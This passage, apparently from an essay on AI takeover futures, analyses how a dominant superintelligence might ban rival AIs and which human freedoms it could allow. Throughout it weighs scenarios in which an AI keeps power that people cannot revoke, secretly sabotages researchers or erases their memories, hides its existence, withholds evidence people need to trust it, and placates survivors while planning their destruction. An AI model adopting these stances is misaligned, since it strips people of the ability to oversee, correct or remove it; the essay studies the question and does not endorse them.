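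To see how much good institutions could help, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a strictly limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep authority over everything else. They can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and it ends unless they periodically renew it. Rost finds that the arrangement fails four of six requirements for acceptable authority, even if the AI sincerely tries to do its job. Better design might fix two of the failures, by keeping the AI's role from growing and ensuring society could cope if the system broke down. Rost thinks the other two require new political theory, because nobody knows how to justify decisions to people who cannot understand them, or how to prevent domination when one side is permanently far more capable.

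All this assumes that humans have a legal right to dismiss the AI, which people under a dominant AI would lack. They might at most have a right to object. In the European Union, if enough national parliaments complain that a proposed law should be left to member states, the European Commission has to review it. Twelve parliaments complained in 2012 about a proposal on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments. The rules would have allowed it to go ahead despite the complaints. People with a similar right could protest the expansion of the AI's ban but not stop it.

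### The same ban under an aligned AI or a human government

An AI that bans rival superintelligences is not necessarily misaligned. An AI that fully shared human goals would also want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence that did not share them. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a proposal on an online forum, recommends that developers choose a single goal for superintelligence and let the systems with that goal stop any system with a different goal.

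Humans might impose such a ban without any AI. Scher and colleagues want governments to do so by treaty, and a world government could make it an ordinary law. Sparrow suggests that people should try to make AI research as unacceptable as work on chemical weapons. A single country might also ban rivals for its own benefit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could put itself at the top of a global hierarchy, and it would then have a strong motive to keep other states from catching up.

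People would therefore learn very little about an AI from its ban on rivals. Suppose they think their AI is equally likely to be aligned or merely lenient, and they expect 90 percent of aligned AIs and 99 percent of lenient ones to impose a ban. If theirs imposes one, the probability that it is lenient rises only from 50 to 52 percent. They would learn more by finding out who could revise the ban, by what process and for whose benefit.

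| Source of the ban | Who can revise it | Process | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty between governments | The governments | Negotiation or withdrawal | Humanity, if the governments act in good faith |
| Democratic world government | Voters | Elections and legislation | Humanity |
| One dominant state | That state | Its own politics | That state |
| Aligned AI that people can overrule | People | An agreed procedure | Humanity |
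| Aligned AI that people cannot overrule | The AI | Its judgement of human interests | Humanity |
| Lenient dominant AI | The AI | Its judgement of the danger to itself | The AI |

By Pettit's standard, an aligned AI that people could not overrule would dominate them just as a lenient one would. Nesov expects that if humanity survives, it will be governed by superintelligence whether AIs take over or people align them. If that is right, people might lose the power to overrule AI even without a takeover.

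Humans under a ban on rival AI would still be much better off with an aligned AI than with a lenient one, because an aligned AI would change the ban when that was good for them. If someone found a safe way to build a second superintelligence that served humanity, an aligned AI could allow the project and even help with it, whereas a lenient AI would want to stop it.

### Ending the AI's rule or governing beneath it

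An AI that intends to stay in power cannot allow human autonomy that includes the ability to end its rule. This would be true even if nobody could build a rival, because people could also end its rule with a working off-switch. A rival is a special problem because even if the AI took away every army and off-switch, people might still be able to build one using ordinary freedoms, such as the freedom to make computers and study mathematics.

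The argument that humanity's ability to build rival AI is a barrier to returning power is much weaker if autonomy means self-rule under the AI. People could write their own laws, run their own economy and perhaps vote on how to use part of the galaxy, even if they couldn't build a rival. The AI would find this intolerable only if it could not enforce the ban without unacceptable sacrifices while people governed themselves. That is most likely if a rival can be built with so little hardware that the ban has to cover household computers and much of science.

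The AI could also make its power over people less arbitrary without giving up its position. Bales notes that a group of AIs could create institutions that limit what its members can do to humans, especially if some of them cared about human flourishing. The group might require several AIs with different goals to agree before any of them could overturn a human law or extend the ban. People would not control these institutions, so they would remain unfree if power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, but they would be partly free if known and reliable rules are enough. No single AI could take away their rights, although all of them acting together could.

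## Which freedoms a lenient AI could allow

Rules that reliably constrained the AIs would be worth more to people if they protected a wide range of freedoms. A lenient AI could offer many combinations of territory, technology and self-government, each with a different chance of humans building a rival AI. The table lists arrangements roughly from most to least restrictive.

| Arrangement | What people may do | How a rival could still arise | What the AI spends | Power humans keep |
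|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve without advanced technology | Farm, trade, worship, raise families | Descendants slowly rebuild industry | Land, sunlight, a few guards | Local custom and law |
| Solar system at a fixed technical level | Settle nearby planets, use approved technology | Secret research over many generations | One star, permanent policing of invention | National or world government |
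| Modern society with AI-supplied computing | Most science, business and politics | Hidden chip factories, misuse of permitted AI | Chip factories and inspections | Ordinary government, without control of hardware |
| Uploads or virtual worlds | Almost anything inside the world | Minds or programs that grow inside it | Hardware and electricity | The world's internal rules |
| Everything except rival AI | Use any other technology, travel widely | Enhancement, or a method nobody foresaw | Surveillance of research everywhere | Nearly everything, subject to one veto |
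| Distant territory | Anything, once out of reach | Openly | The territory and its border defences | Full control there, none elsewhere |

An AI could offer several of these freedoms at once. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes one possible future in which a benevolent AI dictator divides the world into sectors with different ways of life, and people can move between them.

### Reserves and zoos

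The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and Indian law keeps outsiders about nine kilometres away. They run their own affairs completely and have no influence over India. A dominant AI could keep all of humanity in much the same way, without electricity or advanced machines.

Tegmark's "reversion" scenario shows how drastic the change would be. An engineered disease cuts the world's population to about 100 million and kills everyone who understands science. Robots raze the cities, teach the survivors to live with early medieval tools, and stop anyone who tries to record or recreate modern technology. The AI then destroys itself. Tegmark thinks this would keep people free of AI for more than a thousand years, but not indefinitely.

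A dominant AI would remain to stop later generations from rebuilding and to deflect the asteroids that Tegmark says would eventually threaten a society without technology. A lenient AI would presumably not begin with a massacre, so it would have to feed the many people whom medieval farming could not support.

In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some humans for much the same reasons people keep pandas. A small breeding population needs almost no resources and is interesting to watch. Tegmark points out that zoos are run more for visitors than for pandas, so the humans' lives would probably be less fulfilling than they could be. In another version, the AI's designers told it to keep at least a billion people safe and happy, and it confines them to a happiness factory with virtual reality and drugs.

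A reserve would make a rival AI very unlikely, and it would suit an AI that wanted people to survive but did not care how they lived. An AI that valued their freedom would choose a reserve only if it thought even modest technology was extremely dangerous.

### Confinement to the solar system

From the 1630s to the 1850s, Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad, restricted the size of ships, and kept gunmaking in a few licensed workshops. Cities and the arts flourished under these limits, and the policy collapsed only after American warships arrived in 1853. A dominant AI that imposed similar limits on the solar system would face no outside power unless it encountered aliens.

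Soares raised the possibility of such confinement in reply to a critic of *But why would the AI kill us?* The critic thought it misleading to tell people AI would kill them if many would probably survive. Soares thought such confinement unlikely, but was not confident that humanity would get nothing, and mentioned possibilities such as a spare asteroid turned into a computer, an alien zoo or, with luck, a star.

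The critic answered that a small share of resources need not mean confinement or low technology. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a figure of about four billion reachable galaxies, which supports this. If an average galaxy has a hundred billion stars, a billionth of the total is four galaxies and a trillionth is 400 million stars. An AI willing to give people even a trillionth of its holdings could give them far more than one solar system. Sharing advanced technology would take even fewer resources, since a design is easy to copy.

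An AI that confined people anyway would need some other reason. It might care only that they survive, or it might fear what they would do with more resources. The critic is right about resources, but people with four galaxies would be much harder to guard than people with one planet, and the AI might hold them back for that reason alone.

### Computing that the AI supplies

People could keep a modern society if the AI made their processors and limited what those processors could do, but the AI could then shut down most of their economy by withholding chips. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that recommends limits on computing to prevent superintelligence, predicts that such limits would still allow an enormous industry in "Tool AI", meaning systems that help people with their work and do not act as independent agents.

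The essay also discusses programs that come with a mathematical proof of some property, for example that a person can shut them down. The same method could make AI-supplied hardware easier to trust. The AI could publish a chip's design with a proof that the chip blocks large training runs and does nothing else, and people could check the proof with a short program of their own. They would still have to confirm that the chips they received matched the design.

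The AI might also damage this society by helping too much. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, scientists see no real point in discovering things because the AI already knows the answers, and many people come to find their lives pleasant but meaningless. Nesov suggests that a superintelligence looking after people as well as possible would avoid solving too many of the problems that give them something to work towards. It could leave much of science to them if it was confident that their discoveries would not lead to a rival AI.

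### Uploads and virtual worlds

Humanity would use the fewest resources as software. If each uploaded person ran on 20 watts, as a brain does, eight billion would need 160 billion watts, roughly a millionth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Simulating their surroundings would take more. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post thought AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other minds. Such AIs would leave humanity alone because it was already there, even if it got only a virtual world with no room to grow.

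A computer inside a virtual world does real computation on the AI's hardware, so people could in principle create a superintelligence there. They could also expand their own minds. Tegmark discusses Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, in which some people live almost entirely in virtual reality while machines look after their bodies. He thinks uploading them would be the natural next step, and it is unclear what would then stop them from expanding their minds until they became superintelligent.

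The dominant AI could stop humans from building a rival by limiting how much computation their world received. A rival that developed anyway would have to escape, perhaps by finding a flaw in the software or persuading one of the dominant AI's guards to help it.

Uploads could have more choice in daily life than anyone has ever had. They could vote to change the climate or the strength of gravity. But the AI could pause, copy or alter them at any time, so they would depend on it even more than people in a reserve.

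### The gatekeeper and the protector god

Of Tegmark's scenarios, the gatekeeper best fits an AI that fears a rival but would otherwise like people to be free. Its only goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent another superintelligence. It uses the least intrusive surveillance it can devise to watch for attempts to build one, and spreads ideas that make people proud to govern themselves without superintelligence. If researchers persist, it tries to discourage them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work. It might use microscopic machines to erase their memories of any progress.

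People could do nearly everything else. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a Future of Life Institute summary of the book, adds that the gatekeeper's world has many helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence, and people who are part machine. Those people would be an obvious danger if they kept improving themselves. The gatekeeper would also have to watch for methods of building a rival AI that nobody had thought of, so it would have to monitor many fields.

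Tegmark expects critics to object that the gatekeeper would permanently hold back technology. If people needed superintelligence to settle the galaxy, they might never leave the solar system. The gatekeeper also would not stop people from causing terrible suffering or killing themselves off. A lenient dominant AI could do better on both problems, because it would already know how to travel between stars and might care about human welfare.

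Tegmark's gatekeeper wants nothing for itself, because people designed it to keep them in charge as life spread through space. A dominant AI, however, would have its own plans for the galaxies. If it acted as a gatekeeper everywhere, it would have returned power to humans, subject only to a veto on building rival AI. Humans would have local self-rule if it did this only on Earth and kept everything else.

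The gatekeeper prefers methods that people do not notice, which would also be a poor choice for an AI that valued autonomy. An open ban would disrupt more careers, but people could understand it and plan around it. Researchers who kept losing their memories might spend their lives on projects that the AI would never let them finish.

Tegmark's protector god is even more secretive, hiding so well that many people doubt it exists. It works to make people happy, but only in ways that let them feel in control. It might arrange for a future tyrant to die of a stroke, or avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck. It has to let some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal it. It may also slow human technology to avoid detection.

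After an open takeover, an AI could play this role only if it first made people forget what had happened. They would then feel free but have no more power than before, and they could not object to rules they did not know about. The AI might prefer secrecy because people who had never heard of superintelligence would be less likely to try to build it.

### A distant territory

An AI could give people a territory so far away that it no longer had to supervise them. They could then do whatever they liked, including building a superintelligence, and the AI would have to rely on distance and its defences.

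The expansion of the universe could eventually make such a gift safe. As Nesov notes, gravity holds clusters of galaxies together while the clusters drift apart at an accelerating rate. After enough time, nothing that leaves one cluster can reach another. This will take more than a hundred billion years for neighbouring clusters, but far less for very distant ones. An AI could send people to a cluster near the edge of what anyone can reach, and by the time they arrived they would be unable to return. They could still threaten any territory the AI held near their new cluster.

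The size of the gift would matter too. An AI that valued human freedom at a billionth of its holdings would give up a small group of about four galaxies. A cluster of a thousand galaxies would be 250 times as much, or one part in four million of everything within reach. If the AI sent no guards, the settlers would be free from domination in a way that nobody would be under the other arrangements. But they would have no influence anywhere else, and the journey would take billions of years.

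### Sorting freedoms by risk

To build a rival AI, people need hardware, knowledge and somewhere to work unobserved. Freedom in family life, religion, art and most local laws provides none of these, so even an AI that hardly valued freedom could allow it in those areas.

Suppose an AI values human freedom at a trillionth of its holdings, too little for it to accept supervised self-government in the earlier example. If a tenth of that value comes from religious freedom, and a rival would take half of everything, the AI should allow religion unless doing so adds more than a one in five trillion chance of a rival. Prayer does not help people build computers, so the decision would be easy. It would be harder if a church wanted buildings that the AI could not see into.

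A town could set its own taxes, marriage rules and punishments for theft without making a rival AI any more likely, but a law that kept out the AI's inspectors would be dangerous. Larger families would add a little risk, because a population that grew a thousandfold would contain far more people who might try to build one.

Tegmark's benevolent dictator AI bans weapons, limits how many children people have and forbids them to build a superintelligence. Only the last rule does much to prevent a rival. A ban on guns mainly protects people from one another, since guns would be useless against the AI, and population control mainly saves resources. An AI concerned only about rivals could drop both rules.

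Making chips, doing unsupervised research, enhancing human minds and settling beyond the AI's reach would each add much more risk. Chip making would give people the hardware to build a rival AI, research and enhancement would give them the knowledge, and distant settlement would give them somewhere to work unobserved.

These freedoms are most dangerous in combination. People who study how machines learn but have only simple computers cannot easily build a rival AI, and neither can people who make powerful chips but know nothing about AI. The AI could let each settlement vote on which freedom it wanted, but it would then have to control what people carried or sent between settlements, which would take away some of their freedom to travel and communicate.

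The freedom to investigate the AI is an especially difficult case. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems win a war and keep the survivors pleasantly entertained. Many people fall in love with AI companions meant to placate them. The systems secretly build an economy that does not need humans, then use people and the rest of the biosphere as building materials and fuel. The survivors do not foresee this because they no longer have the power to investigate security matters.

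A lenient AI would have no such plan, but people could confirm this only by inspecting its factories and studying its designs. What they learned might help them build a rival superintelligence, so an AI that feared a rival would want to withhold the evidence they would need to trust it.

### Earning the AI's trust

The AI might relax its limits on people if they obeyed them for a long time. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes eight moral principles that a conscious superintelligence might hold, but states that no empirical evidence supports them. One is that it would make finer moral distinctions than people do, so it would judge individuals by their own actions instead of blaming all of humanity for what some people did. Such an AI could give more freedom to people it trusted before it trusted everyone.

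Another principle is that an AI might treat weaker beings well because it hoped its own, more powerful successors would treat it the same way. An AI that wanted its successors to let it govern itself would then have a reason to let humans govern themselves. Van Belle has high confidence in both principles, but also in a third, opposing principle that an AI would put its own needs ahead of those of less conscious species.

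Good behaviour by itself would be slow to reassure the AI. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If nobody has tried to build a rival in *n* years, it puts the chance that somebody will try next year at

1 / (*n* + 2)

After a thousand peaceful years, the estimated risk is still about one in a thousand for the next year and 50 percent for the next thousand years. The AI would have to wait about a billion years for the estimated annual risk to fall to one in a billion.

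A superintelligence would have better evidence of whether it could trust people than a count of peaceful years. It could study their brains, or run copies of uploads in a simulation that seemed unguarded and see what they did. That could build trust much faster, but it would be a grave intrusion on the people it copied, and copies who suspected a test would have a reason to behave well. The AI might still not come to trust humanity, because each generation brings new people whom it has not tested.

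### Waiting for the AI's lead to grow

The AI might also relax its limits as it spread and improved its defences, because a rival could then take only a smaller share of its holdings. If a rival could take at most one of the AI's four billion galaxies, the AI would lose no more than 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its holdings. An AI that valued human freedom at a billionth of its holdings would then leave people unwatched even if it were certain they would build a rival. This is the most promising of the four routes because it does not require people to prove anything or the AI to become kinder.

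The return of power could stall when technology reached its limits and people began to catch up. The AI's lead would then consist almost entirely of resources, so it would shrink if the AI gave people more of them. The AI might give people complete technological freedom because they had so little territory, but for the same reason it would not want to give them much more territory. They would have no say in the rest of civilisation unless the AI gave them one separately.

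### A formal voice in the AI's decisions

Voting doesn't require chips, so the AI could let people take part in its decisions without making it easier for them to build a rival. It might let them decide how to use a few galaxies, or give them a seat on a council of AIs. Suppose ten AIs and one human representative decide by majority, and each AI is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. The AIs would split evenly in 252 of the 1,024 possible combinations of votes, so the human would decide about a quarter of all votes. If the AIs usually agreed, the human's vote would almost never decide the outcome.

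People would have a stronger claim to a voice if the AI needed something from them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even people trapped under a selfish AI would have some bargaining power, because it cannot steal what they have not yet made. If it took too much, they could threaten to produce only enough to live on. The AI would therefore take only part of their output.

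Rulers have given way under similar pressure. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with Scotland. A dominant AI would face such pressure only while it wanted things that humans produce. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post imagined people doing an AI's least important work in exchange for batteries. A mature superintelligence with no use for human labour could ignore a strike.

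People would therefore have the most leverage during the transition, when the AI might still depend on their factories and skills. They could use it to win a formal vote in the AI's decisions, but once the AI no longer needed them, that vote would last only as long as the AI chose to respect it. A lenient AI might do so, especially if the vote seldom changed anything it cared about, so people could keep their vote for millions of years and still have very little influence.

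### Merging with AI

People who enhanced themselves or merged with AI systems might understand the dominant AI's reasoning and take part in its work as equals. The AI could design the changes itself and check how each one affected a person's aims. It might see people who shared some of its systems as a much smaller threat than ordinary people with a hidden laboratory, and trust them with real decisions.

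The AI would have a strong reason to favour changes that made people share its goals. If people had to adopt those goals before they could gain power, the AI would be giving power to people who no longer wanted what humans want. Similarly, Soares would count humanity as dead if an AI replaced it with an optimised imitation.

Enhancing people without changing their goals would be a truer way to return power to them, but it could also turn someone into a rival. The AI would probably stop the enhancements before anyone became intelligent enough to challenge it. People might then become far more capable than anyone alive today but still be far less capable than the AI.

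### The limit set by a small share of resources

Nesov points out that even if the AI lifted every ban, a small, fixed share of matter and energy would keep individual humans from ever reaching the level of the strongest superintelligences. People could reach the limit of their share quite soon. If humanity's energy use grew by 2 percent a year from today's 20 trillion watts, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 460 years, and the Sun's entire output in about 1,500. After that, people with only one star would have to choose between more minds and larger ones. The Sun's output could run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds at 20 watts each, or 20 trillion minds that each used a trillion times as much power.

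In the very distant future, the share would shrink. Stars will burn out, black holes will evaporate, and protons may decay. Nesov expects a civilisation with a tiny share would then have to become smaller or end.

To let people keep growing, the AI would have to give them more matter and energy, which even a superintelligence eventually runs short of. Nesov therefore thinks that, of all the hardships people might suffer under a lenient AI, only permanent disempowerment would take a significant share of the AI's resources to fix.
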